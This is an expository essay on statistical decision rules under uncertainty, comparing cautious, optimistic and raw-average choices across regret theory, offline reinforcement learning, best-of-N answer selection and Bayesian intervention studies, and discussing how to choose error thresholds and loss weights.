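Xiao and colleagues prove that all these rules have nearly the same worst-case regret. With $k$ options, let $b=\sqrt{2\ln(k/\delta)}$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every average is within $b/\sqrt{n_i}$ of the truth. If $c$ lies between $-b$ and $b$, the bonus or penalty moves each score by at most another $b/\sqrt{n_i}$, so every score is within $2b/\sqrt{n_{\min}}$ of the truth, where $n_{\min}$ is the number of outcomes for the least-covered option. The chosen option scores at least as high as the truly best option, so it is at most $4b/\sqrt{n_{\min}}$ worse.

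No rule can improve on this by much. The least-covered option could be better than the alternative by about $1/\sqrt{n_{\min}}$ in one possible world and worse by the same amount in another. No rule can reliably distinguish these worlds from the data, so any rule will often choose wrongly in at least one. This lower limit and the upper one differ only by a factor of about $\sqrt{\ln(kn)}$, where $n$ is the total number of outcomes.

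This result is less surprising given that the worst case depends almost entirely on the option with the least data. With ten options worth between 0 and 1, the upper bound drops below 1 only if every option has at least about 440 outcomes, so one option with fewer makes the guarantee useless for every rule in the family.

### What each rule needs from the data

More detailed bounds do separate the rules. Number the options from best to worst, and let $\Delta_i$ be how much worse option $i$ is than the best. Leaving out a small term $\delta$, the regret bounds are

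$$\text{cautious:}\quad \min_i\Big\{\Delta_i + \frac{2b}{\sqrt{n_i}}\Big\}$$

$$\text{raw average:}\quad \min_i\Big\{\Delta_i + \frac{b}{\sqrt{n_i}} + \max_{j>i}\frac{b}{\sqrt{n_j}}\Big\}$$

$$\text{optimistic:}\quad \min_i\Big\{\Delta_i + \max_{j>i}\frac{2b}{\sqrt{n_j}}\Big\}$$

The cautious rule needs plenty of data on one good option. The optimistic rule needs plenty of data on every option that is worse than some good one, so that no bad option can earn a large bonus. The raw-average rule needs both. For each $i$, its expression is the average of the other two, so its bound can never be the smallest of the three. (These are only upper bounds. The raw average did win the middle row of the table.)

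When past decision makers tried some options many times and ignored the rest, the cautious rule will find a good option if they tried at least one. If they tried only bad options, the cautious rule will pick the least bad of them, while the optimistic rule will do better by picking something untried.

Xiao and colleagues argue that the first situation is much more common. Their Proposition 1 gives unlimited data to $m$ of the $k$ options, chosen at random, and a single outcome to each of the others. The cautious rule's bound is then lower than the optimistic rule's with probability at least

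$$1 - \frac{m!\,(k-m)!}{k!}.$$

This is 99.6% when five of ten options are well covered. The only exception is when the well-covered options are exactly the $m$ worst. The same argument works against the raw average.

The proposition compares bounds on regret, not regret itself, so Xiao and colleagues also ran simulations with 100 options, whose values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, and averaged the results over 500 runs. The cautious rule had the lowest regret when 30% of the data came from either the best option or the tenth best. The optimistic rule had the lowest regret when the data included very little on the best option, or very little on any of the ten best. In another test, where the well-covered options were chosen at random, the cautious rule won on a share of problems that quickly approached 100% as the number of options grew.

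Caution loses its advantage when there are only two options. Proposition 1 gives a probability of only one half, and in the simulations the cautious and optimistic rules each won half the problems. The argument from large numbers of options therefore gives no reason for caution to someone comparing a well-measured status quo with a single uncertain proposal. As far as regret is concerned, they should lean towards the status quo only if proposals of this kind usually turn out worse.

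Real coverage is rarely random, though. Doctors prescribe a drug more often if it seems to work, so a drug may be rarely used because it seemed to work poorly. In that case the amount of data is itself evidence about quality, and it favours the cautious rule. A Bayesian could account for this by giving rarely used drugs a lower prior mean, and would then need no separate penalty.

### No rule is nearly best on every problem

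A more ambitious aim is a rule that does nearly as well on each problem as any sensible rule could. Xiao and colleagues count a rule as sensible if its worst-case regret is within a constant factor of the lowest possible, and they prove that no rule achieves this aim, even for two options.

Suppose two options have 25 observed outcomes each, and one is better by 0.5. Choosing the option with the higher average picks the worse one 3.9% of the time. A biased rule that adds 0.4 to the first option's average before comparing picks the worse one only 0.07% of the time if the first option is better, but 36% of the time if the second is. When the first option is better, the unbiased rule therefore has about 53 times as much regret as the biased one. With 100 outcomes each and 0.2 added instead of 0.4, it has about 550 times as much.

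The biased rule still counts as sensible because its bias shrinks as the data grow. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, no rule has a lower error rate than the unbiased one on the harder of the two mirror-image problems. Every rule therefore does much worse than a biased competitor on at least one of them, and the ratio of their error rates grows without limit as data accumulate.

Xiao and colleagues conclude that "any reasonable algorithm is equally optimal, or not optimal", depending on the problem. But the ratio of the two regrets is large only because the competitor's regret is almost zero. With 100 outcomes each, the regrets are about 0.0001 and 0.0000002, and hardly anyone would choose a rule based on that difference. The theorem rules out one mathematical definition of a best rule, but it doesn't show that the choice of rule is unimportant when data are scarce. The table with three options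 suggests that the choice does matter in that case.

### A criterion that favours caution

Xiao and colleagues then look for a criterion that does single out one rule. They divide the regret on each problem by the difficulty of estimating the best option's value if one already knew which option was best. This difficulty is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n_{\text{best}}}$, where $n_{\text{best}}$ is the number of outcomes in the data for the best option.

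The cautious rule does well by this measure because its regret is at most twice the best option's margin when all the margins hold. Its ratio of regret to difficulty never exceeds a constant times $\sqrt{\ln n}$, while the other two rules have no such limit. Suppose the best option is worth 0.1 more than its only rival, and the rival has a single outcome in the data. The raw-average rule then picks the rival at least 46% of the time, even if the best option has a million outcomes. As the best option gains outcomes, the difficulty shrinks towards zero but the rule's regret stays above 0.046, so the ratio grows without limit. The optimistic rule's ratio also grows without limit in this case.

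This criterion nearly assumes its conclusion, because it puts little weight on missing a best option that has little data, which is the cautious rule's typical mistake. If we divided by the difficulty of estimating the worse options instead, the optimistic rule would beat the cautious one for the same reason. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the result "only provides a characterization of pessimism". They write that caution is beneficial when the data are informative about the best option's value. That depends on how the data came about, which we can't determine from the theory.

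### A rare action that is also a bad one

Caution suits the experiment in *Bayesian transfer for offline Q-learning with multi-task Gaussian processes*. A penalty there steered the choice away from an action that the data covered poorly, and it helped most when there was the least data.

The policy that generated the data for the main task took this action only 3% of the time. A record of 30 steps, the smallest size, has a 40% chance of containing no example of it. At 170 steps, the largest size, the chance falls to 0.6%, which probably explains why the penalty matters less at that size.

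But the rare action is also worse by design. Its values centre on −0.45, compared with −0.22 to −0.28 for the other three actions, so avoiding it is usually right. The model starts with a prior mean of zero, which is too high for all four actions. More data correct this for the common actions, but the rare action's estimate stays closer to zero, making it look better than it is. This is probably one reason the mean rule chose it so often. The model could also borrow data from five related tasks, which may have added to the error because the rare action is the best choice in two of them.

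In this benchmark, the penalty largely compensates for a prior that is too favourable to unfamiliar actions. A prior centred on −0.35 might have removed much of the penalty's benefit. If the rare action had been the best one, the same penalty would have done harm.

A theorem in the paper breaks down what a cautious policy can lose at a single decision. The loss is at most the sum of four terms:

- the gap between the best action and the best action that the data support well enough for the policy to consider
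- the error in the estimate for that best supported action
- the error in the estimate for the chosen action
- the penalty on the best supported action.

A larger penalty only makes this bound worse, because the theorem doesn't assume the penalty is as large as the error in the chosen action's estimate. If it is, the third term drops out, and caution has a benefit as well as a drawback.

### Averaging over models without a penalty

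*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) drops the penalty. Its method, NEUBAY, fits 100 models of how a simulated robot responds to its controls and treats them as draws from a posterior. It trains a controller to maximize average reward across the models. The controller has a memory, so during use it can infer which models fit what has happened so far.

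That memory gives NEUBAY an advantage over someone making a single choice. Ni and colleagues give an example with two slot machines. The data show that the first pays out half the time and contain nothing on the second. A controller with a large enough penalty stays with the first machine forever. NEUBAY's controller tries the second one briefly and keeps whichever is better, so it loses a little if the second is worse and gains a lot if it is better.

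Suppose the second machine's payout rate is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Someone with a single play expects 0.5 from either machine. Someone with 100 plays can try the second machine ten times, then stay with whichever machine looks better, and earn about 0.60 per play on average. The extra 0.10 comes entirely from what they learn after their first choice.

In larger tests, Ni and colleagues compared NEUBAY with many existing methods on 33 data sets of recorded robot control. They scored each method on a scale where 0 matches random behaviour and 100 matches an expert.

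| Benchmark | Number of data sets | NEUBAY | Best rival average |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Adroit (hand manipulation) | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| AntMaze (navigation) | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

(For Adroit and AntMaze, the rivals are only those that also learn a model of the environment.)

On every benchmark, the best competing method was conservative and had a higher average than NEUBAY, although NEUBAY set new records on seven individual data sets. NEUBAY's success depended on coverage. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 data sets from poor controllers and 5 of 7 with medium-quality behaviour and moderately broad coverage, but only 3 of 15 with medium-quality behaviour and narrow coverage. This pattern fits the bounds of Xiao and colleagues, since narrow data from a decent controller contain a fairly good policy but little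 information about the alternatives.

A more direct test adds a penalty to NEUBAY and leaves the rest of the method unchanged. On D4RL locomotion, small penalties made almost no difference (79.8 and 80.4, versus 80.1 without a penalty), and the largest reduced the score to 57.4. On NeoRL, every penalty lowered the average. But some tasks improved greatly. On one narrow data set for a hopping robot, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. The best penalty size varied between tasks.

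These comparisons somewhat favour the version without a penalty, because Ni and colleagues tuned two settings for each data set by measuring performance in the true environment, then kept the same settings when they added penalties. Such tuning is common in the field, but a decision maker with only a fixed data set can't do it.

NEUBAY also keeps some caution in another form, by stopping a simulated run as soon as the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the recorded data. Lowering this threshold to the 90% quantile of recorded disagreement stops runs much earlier, and it cut the D4RL locomotion score from 80.1 to 22.5. When a run stops, the method fills in the remaining reward with its own estimate, which tends to be too high. With a discount of 0.99 per step, that estimate has a weight of 95% after 5 steps but only 8% after 256. Long runs therefore limit the overestimation that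 a penalty would otherwise have to correct.

Lin, Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief*, take a middle course. At each update their method, PhyB, draws ten models, keeps the five that predict the lowest future value, and gives the lowest of these the most weight. The two papers share twelve data sets, which cover three robots and four kinds of recorded behaviour. Averaging the published scores over the robots gives:

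| Recorded behaviour | NEUBAY (no penalty) | PhyB (moderately cautious) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 31.9 | 30.7 |
| Varied, from a controller in training | 94.0 | 90.3 |
| Medium-quality and expert mixed | 115.0 | 112.8 |
| Medium-quality only | 79.7 | 93.1 |

NEUBAY is slightly ahead in three rows. PhyB is well ahead in the row with the narrowest coverage, and almost all of that lead comes from the hopping robot. The methods differ in many other ways, and PhyB used the same settings for every data set, so small differences mean little.

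Lin and colleagues conclude that low-quality data call for more pessimism. This seems to contradict Ni and colleagues, but the evidence for it is thin. On the random data, making PhyB more pessimistic raised the score for one robot by 3%, lowered it for another by 5% and left the third almost unchanged. Lin and colleagues have better evidence for their other conclusion, that too much pessimism hurts when the data are good. On the expert data, less pessimism improved the score for all three robots, by between 1% and 5%.

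### Choosing among many generated answers

To get better answers from a language model, *best-of-N* sampling has it write $N$ answers to a question and gives the user the one that a second model (the *reward model*) scores highest. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) shows that accuracy first rises with $N$ and then falls. With many candidates, some will be unusual answers that the reward model overrates, and the search selects them. This is a severe form of the optimizer's curse, because a larger search eventually makes the chosen answer worse, in addition to making it fall further short of its score.

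Their remedy is a penalty for unusual answers:

1. Collect typical answers from the language model.
2. Train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of each answer.
3. For a new answer, measure how far the prediction is from the actual representation. The error should be small for familiar kinds of answer and large for unfamiliar ones.
4. Subtract a multiple of this error from the reward, and choose the answer with the highest result.

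They train the network only on questions from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They then test it on new GSM8K questions, on the harder problems in MATH-500, and on BigBench-Hard, which includes reasoning outside mathematics. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at the best $N$ and at $N = 512$.

| Test | Reward only | Reward minus penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
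| MATH-500 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

The penalty helps on all three tests, especially with many candidates. It reduces the decline but doesn't eliminate it, although Yu and colleagues describe accuracy on GSM8K as rising steadily with $N$.

They also prove that the penalty helps in a simplified model, where an answer is a list of normally distributed features. The true reward depends on some of these features, and the learned reward equals the true reward plus a spurious term that depends on the others. If the spurious term has $\rho$ times the standard deviation of the true reward, choosing the highest learned reward achieves on average a fraction

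$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\rho^2}}$$

of the true reward of the best candidate. A large enough penalty on the spurious features limits the shortfall to a constant that doesn't depend on $N$. The best candidate's reward keeps growing, roughly like $\sqrt{2\ln N}$, so the shortfall eventually becomes negligible in comparison.

For example, suppose there is one spurious feature, $\rho = 1$, and the true reward has a standard deviation of 1. The best of 512 candidates is worth 3.04 on average. Choosing by the learned reward alone gets 2.15, while an ideal penalty guarantees at least 2.25. The guaranteed value is higher than the unpenalised method's average once there are more than about 190 candidates.

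In this model, however, the unpenalised method also keeps improving as $N$ grows, because it always gets 71% of an increasing amount. The theorem therefore doesn't explain the fall in accuracy that the penalty is meant to prevent. The theorem also assumes that the network trains on answers without spurious features. In the experiments, the training answers come from the same language model as the candidates, so they presumably contain some of the same flaws.

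The penalty measures how unusual an answer is, which isn't quite the same as how uncertain its score is. Larger networks predicted the representations more accurately but gave slightly worse results, because they also predicted unusual answers well. Using a random network's representation instead of the reward model's lowered accuracy on GSM8K at $N=512$ from 81.0% to at most 74.9%. In one example from Yu and colleagues, the top-scoring answer out of 1,000 was long, wrong and not in the required format, and the penalty moved it to 996th place, so some of the benefit may come from preferring answers in the usual format.

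On the two harder tests, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical answer worked best, because the reward model had become so unreliable that giving its scores any weight made the results worse. On GSM8K, the best mix gave the penalty 80% of the weight. Someone without correct answers to check against could not easily tell which situation they were in.

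## How much average gain does caution cost, and how much harm does it prevent?

Caution reduces average gain even when the posterior is exactly right. For a single proposed change with the same prior standard deviation (5) and standard error (3.75) as Change A, the posterior standard deviation is always 3, and the posterior mean varies between data sets with a standard deviation of 4. The gain-quantile rule adopts the change if the posterior mean is above a threshold $c$, which is 4.9 when $\alpha = 0.05$. If each rejection counts as zero gain, the rule's average gain per decision is $4\varphi(c/4)$.

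| $\alpha$ | Changes adopted | Share of adopted changes that do harm | Average gain per decision | Average shortfall per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 20% | 1.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 31% | 10% | 1.40 | 0.047 |
| 0.10 | 17% | 4% | 1.01 | 0.008 |
| 0.05 | 11% | 2% | 0.75 | 0.002 |
| 0.01 | 4% | 0.4% | 0.35 | 0.0001 |

Lowering $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 0.25 prevents about three quarters of the shortfall and gives up only 12% of the average gain. At $\alpha = 0.10$, there is hardly any harm left to prevent. Lowering $\alpha$ further to 0.05 gives up another 0.26 of average gain to avoid 0.006 of shortfall, which is more than 40 units of gain for each unit of shortfall avoided.

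The table assumes a correct posterior. With real data, caution could reduce the average gain by less than the table shows, or even raise it, if the model is overconfident about the changes it rates most highly.

### Simulated data

Mueller and colleagues tested this on simulated data with ten covariates, each spread evenly between −1 and 1. The outcome was a linear function, a quadratic function or a product of two covariates, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. For each sample size they generated 100 data sets, and for each data set they used the rule to choose a change for one newly drawn individual. They knew the true function, so they could calculate the true gain from each change.

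Roughly, the table shows that the rule with $\alpha = 0.5$, which ignores uncertainty, had the higher average gain at larger sample sizes but occasionally proposed very harmful changes. The rule with $\alpha = 0.05$ proposed such changes much more rarely and often proposed no change at all.

Mueller and colleagues report the average advantage of ignoring uncertainty only for larger samples. The posterior is probably less reliable with small samples because the model has to estimate twelve settings, including ten length scales, from the same data. With few observations, some of these estimates will be badly wrong, and the proof that favours the posterior mean no longer applies.

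Changes for a whole population were safer than changes for one individual. None of the population-wide changes did harm in these simulations, presumably because errors for different individuals partly cancelled out.

### News articles

The second experiment used 39,000 articles from the news site Mashable. Mueller and colleagues fitted the model to 5,000 of them and proposed changes to another 300. A proposal could alter up to ten features, each by at most two standard deviations. Both versions of the rule used the same model, constraints and search method, so comparing them directly tests the effect of taking uncertainty into account.

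| Estimated change in popularity | $\alpha = 0.05$ | $\alpha = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.586 | 0.552 |
| Median | 0.578 | 0.555 |
| 5% quantile across articles | 0.126 | 0.105 |
| Harmful changes, out of 300 | 2 | 4 |

(Popularity is the logarithm of the number of shares, rescaled.)

The last row's two harmful changes against four are very weak evidence for the "far fewer harmful interventions" that Mueller and colleagues describe in their slides. If the six harmful changes all concerned different articles, assigning each to a rule by coin toss would produce a split at least this uneven 69% of the time. If the cautious rule's two were also among the other rule's four, the rules would differ on only two articles, and two coin tosses would both favour the same rule half the time. A study that used separate groups of articles would need about 3,500 per rule to have an 80% chance of detecting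 a true difference between harm rates of 0.67% and 1.33%.

There was also little harm to prevent. Even the rule that ignored uncertainty seemed to improve 296 of the 300 articles.

The difference in means is better supported. It is statistically significant in a paired test, and the cautious rule did better on 177 of the 300 articles. But the difference is only 6%, and it is odd that the cautious rule had the higher mean. If the posterior were right and the search always found the best change, ignoring uncertainty would give the higher average. So either something was wrong with the model or the search, or the measure of success favoured the cautious rule.

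Nobody actually edited these articles, so Mueller and colleagues had to estimate how popular each version would be. They based each estimate on the 100 most similar articles among more than 34,000 that they had set aside, giving closer ones more weight. For the original articles, the estimates had a correlation of only 0.28 with actual popularity. Estimates this weak are tolerable for averaging over 300 articles, but much less so for counting how many individual changes reduced popularity.

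It is also likely to be less accurate for the altered versions. Moving each of ten features by two standard deviations shifts an article by $\sqrt{10\times 2^2} = 6.3$ units in the space of 29 features, while two articles chosen at random are typically about $\sqrt{2\times 29} = 7.6$ units apart. An altered article may therefore be unlike any real one, and its nearest neighbours will tend to be less extreme. The score then reflects only part of a large change's predicted effect and misses any harm that appears only at the extremes. In one example, the rule that ignored uncertainty moved all ten features to their limits, while the cautious rule moved several less far and scored 0.04 higher, but how either version would have done with readers is unknown.

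The estimates also rely on the same causal assumptions as the model. Both rules tended to recommend linking to articles that had been widely shared. If those links mostly appear in articles on popular subjects, the set-aside articles will show the same misleading pattern as the training data. One proposal for an entertainment article changed three measures of its topic, which is close to changing the article's subject.

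### Yeast genes

The yeast experiment is the only one of the three in which someone carried out the changes. For each of 16 target genes, the rule used 161 samples of unaltered yeast to propose either switching off one of ten genes or making no change. Mueller and colleagues then looked up what had happened when biologists switched off the proposed gene.

The cautious rule proposed a change for four targets and none for the other 12. Three of the proposals were the best available or close to it, and one was slightly harmful. If each proposal had exactly a 5% chance of harm, at least one in four would be harmful 19% of the time, so this result is little evidence that the rule misses its target of at most 5%.

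Two linear regressions did worse. Between them they found an effective change for only one target, and some of their proposals increased the target's activity instead of reducing it. Both regressions accounted for uncertainty by proposing a change only if an effect was statistically significant at the 5% level, and the one that tested each gene separately also corrected for multiple testing. The Gaussian process was cautious too, and the main difference was that it could fit curves.

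The examples in the paper support that reading. For one target, the multivariate regression selected a gene whose activity had a clear positive correlation with the target's, so switching it off looked promising. But the few samples in which that gene was least active, which are the most informative about switching it off, showed no strong reduction in the target. A straight line can't capture this, however cautiously it is used. Isolating the effect of caution would also require running the Gaussian process with $\alpha = 0.5$, and Mueller and colleagues report no such test for the yeast data.

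The test somewhat favoured all the methods, because Mueller and colleagues picked the ten candidate genes partly for natural activity levels that came close to those of a switched-off gene. They also don't add up the improvement missed in the 12 cases without a proposal, so the experiment doesn't show how much improvement is lost through caution.

### When caution does worse than chance

Caution can reduce the average gain if it leads to inaction too often. *Bayesian Evidence Fusion for Capability Tracking* (2026) simulates decisions about interventions in twelve organisations, with effects estimated from only six training organisations per arm. Average regret was 0.115 for choosing by mean utility, 0.248 for ranking the options at random and 0.293 for a conservative policy. The conservative policy deferred a decision for an average of 6.3 of the twelve organisations, and the benefits it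 missed made it worse than random ranking.

This comparison is based on regret, so it gives no extra weight to the harm that the conservative policy avoids. Whether that harm should get extra weight depends on how bad it is.

### Giving losses more weight

A decision maker who dislikes losses can be cautious without abandoning expected utility. Suppose they count every unit gained once and every unit lost $w$ times. Their expected utility from a change with posterior mean $\mu$ and average shortfall $S$ is

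$$\mu - (w-1)S,$$

because the mean already counts each loss once. For the two changes in the running example, this is

$$\text{A: } 1 - 0.763\,(w-1), \qquad \text{B: } 0.6 - 0.0025\,(w-1).$$

A and B are equally good when $w - 1 = 0.4/0.760$, so B is better once a loss counts about 1.53 times as much as an equal gain. A becomes worse than doing nothing at a weight of 2.3, while B does so only at about 237. B is therefore the better choice for someone with even a mild aversion to losses, or an extreme one.

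A fixed $\alpha$ ignores the size of losses beyond the quantile, so it can lead to very different choices from any sensible loss weight. The 5% rule rejects the earlier change that usually loses 0.1 but has a 40% chance of gaining 5, although that change is worth making at any weight below 33. It accepts the change with a 1% chance of losing 50, which is worth making only at a weight below 2, and would still accept it if the possible loss were 5,000.

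$\alpha$ is a reasonable substitute for $w$ when all the gains are normally distributed, but with skewed gains like these it is better to choose $w$ directly.

A decision maker who uses $w$ also has to choose whether to apply it to losses in the true gain, as above, or to losses in the actual result, which includes luck. Suppose a single person receives the change and cares about their own result, and luck adds a standard deviation of 10 to the difference from the status quo. The average shortfall is then 3.68 for A and 3.70 for B. A also has the higher mean, so no aversion to losses would justify choosing B. The case for caution about a single person is therefore weaker than it is when only true gains are counted, unless making someone's prospects worse is bad in itself. When a change affects thousands of people, luck mostly averages out and the weight of 1.53 applies again to the average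 result.

### Choosing alpha

Most people who use 5% probably didn't choose it by considering how bad a harm would be. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that the theory of hypothesis testing gives no rationale for the usual error probabilities and doesn't account for the size of the losses to patients.

Tetenov (2012), in *Statistical treatment choice based on asymmetric minimax regret criteria*, worked out what such a test implies for a planner who has no prior and knows the outcome of the status quo. The planner compares a rule's worst average harm, multiplied by $K$, with the worst average gain it could miss. The best rule makes these two amounts equal.

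For a one-sided 5% test, which adopts a change if its estimate is at least 1.645 standard errors above zero, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The worst missed gain occurs when the true gain is 1.45 standard errors. The test rejects such a change 58% of the time, so it loses 0.84 standard errors on average.
2. The worst harm occurs when the true gain is −0.42 standard errors. The test adopts such a change 1.9% of the time, so it loses 0.0082 standard errors on average.
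3. The first amount is about 102 times the second, so the 5% test is best for a planner with $K = 102$.

*Producing Policy Recommendations* (Opocher, 2026) gives the same weight for the 5% test and about 970 for a 1% test. The Bayesian calculation for a change that only just passes gave weights of about 80 for the 5% test and about 690 for the 1% test. The two approaches make different assumptions, but both imply that someone using the 5% test treats harm as around a hundred times as bad as a missed gain of the same size.

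A better procedure is to estimate how much harm each of the two errors does and derive the threshold from that. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) did this for drug approval in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, using American data on the burden of different diseases. The usual limit on the chance of approving an ineffective drug is 2.5%. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no effective treatment in their analysis, the best limit was 27.9%, so a drug would need an estimated benefit only about 0.6 standard errors above zero, instead of 2. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, the best limit was stricter than 2.5%. The best limit depends heavily on the disease, which is a good reason not to use the same $\alpha$ for every decision.

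Someone who can't choose a value for $w$ can look at the trade-off first. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (Kim and Jang, 2026) chooses the strategy with the best outcome among those with a low enough chance of exceeding a budget. It plots the best outcome available at each tolerated chance, so the decision maker can see how much worse the outcome gets as the limit tightens. The paper limits overspending, but the same plot works for a limit on harm. The table at the start of this section shows one such trade-off, and few people who saw it would pick 1% without a strong reason.

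### One decision or many

An organisation that makes many such choices may care more about its total result than about each change. Suppose it takes A 100 times, and the gains are independent. The total has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 30, so an overall loss is very unlikely and the average shortfall is 0.003. Taking B each time gives a mean total of 60. If the organisation applies its loss weight to the total, B is better only when the weight is above roughly 12,000, compared with 1.53 for a single choice.

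That argument requires the errors to be independent, and even a small correlation weakens it considerably. If the gains of any two changes have a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation of A's total rises from 30 to 99, its average shortfall rises to 8.1, and B becomes better at a weight of about 6. With a correlation of 1, that weight returns to 1.53. A single model scoring all the changes could easily produce a correlation of 0.1.

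The argument also assumes that a gain from one change makes up for a loss from another, which is reasonable for a company adding up its revenue. But if the 100 changes are treatments for 100 patients, one patient's improvement doesn't help another who gets worse, so a doctor may want to apply the loss weight to each patient separately. The threshold then stays at 1.53 for any number of patients.

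Caution is most valuable when a change is hard to undo or nobody will measure its effects. Suppose instead that the decision maker learns the true gain after the first of ten periods and can go back to the status quo. A's losses then last one period while its gains last ten, so the loss weight needed to prefer B rises tenfold, to about 15.

### When the status quo is bad

Making no change can mean missing a large benefit, which can be easy to overlook because the gain from no change is zero. *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (Manski, 2019) gives a hypothetical example. Patients with a terminal cancer live one year on average with the existing treatment. A new treatment would give them either four months or five years. Researchers run a trial with the conventional error rates, which are a 5% chance of adopting the new treatment if it is worse and a 20% chance of rejecting it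 if it is better.

If the new treatment is worse, patients lose an average of $0.05 \times 2/3 = 1/30$ of a year because of the trial's errors. If it is better, they lose an average of $0.20 \times 4 = 4/5$ of a year, which is 24 times as much. Swapping the two error rates would change these losses to 2/15 and 1/5 of a year, so the larger loss would fall from 4/5 to 1/5 of a year.

The gain-quantile rule has the same problem here. Suppose that after the trial, the new treatment has a 90% probability of being better. Switching to it then adds $0.9\times 4 - 0.1\times 2/3 = 3.5$ years of life on average, but the rule at 5% keeps the old treatment because the 10% chance of harm exceeds 5%. Someone would agree with the rule only if they counted a lost month of life at least 54 times as heavily as a gained one. A decision maker who weights them equally should switch whenever the new treatment's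 probability of being better is above 1 in 7.

This example favours change by construction, since the new treatment can add six times as much life as it can take away. If the possible gain and loss were swapped, the same reasoning would support an error limit well below 5%. But large possible gains are more likely when the status quo is bad. If changes in the earlier table had an average gain of 3 instead of 0, because almost anything would be an improvement, the 5% rule would gain 1.16 less per decision than the posterior-mean rule, rather than 0.85 less.

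The loss from not deciding also depends on what happens next. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) studies rules that can decline to recommend a treatment and leave the choice to a human expert or a trusted existing policy. It cites Chow's 1970 principle for classification, which is to abstain when the probability of a mistake is higher than the loss from abstaining divided by the loss from a mistake. Abstaining above a 5% risk therefore makes sense if the loss from abstaining is a twentieth of the loss from a mistake. That could be about right when an expert will look at the case the same afternoon. Manski's patients, however, lose four years if they keep the old treatment when the new one is better, and eight months if they switch by mistake.

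A decision maker who can buy more data can also postpone the choice between a risky change and a bad status quo. *When is statistical evidence strong enough?* (2026) analyses a two-stage study in which adopting a harmful policy counts $K$ times as much as missing an equally large gain, and follow-up evidence has a fixed cost. The best plan collects follow-up evidence if the first estimate falls between two thresholds, then uses a third threshold for the final decision. A decision maker with a fixed data set can't collect more, so abstaining means accepting the status quo for as long as it lasts.
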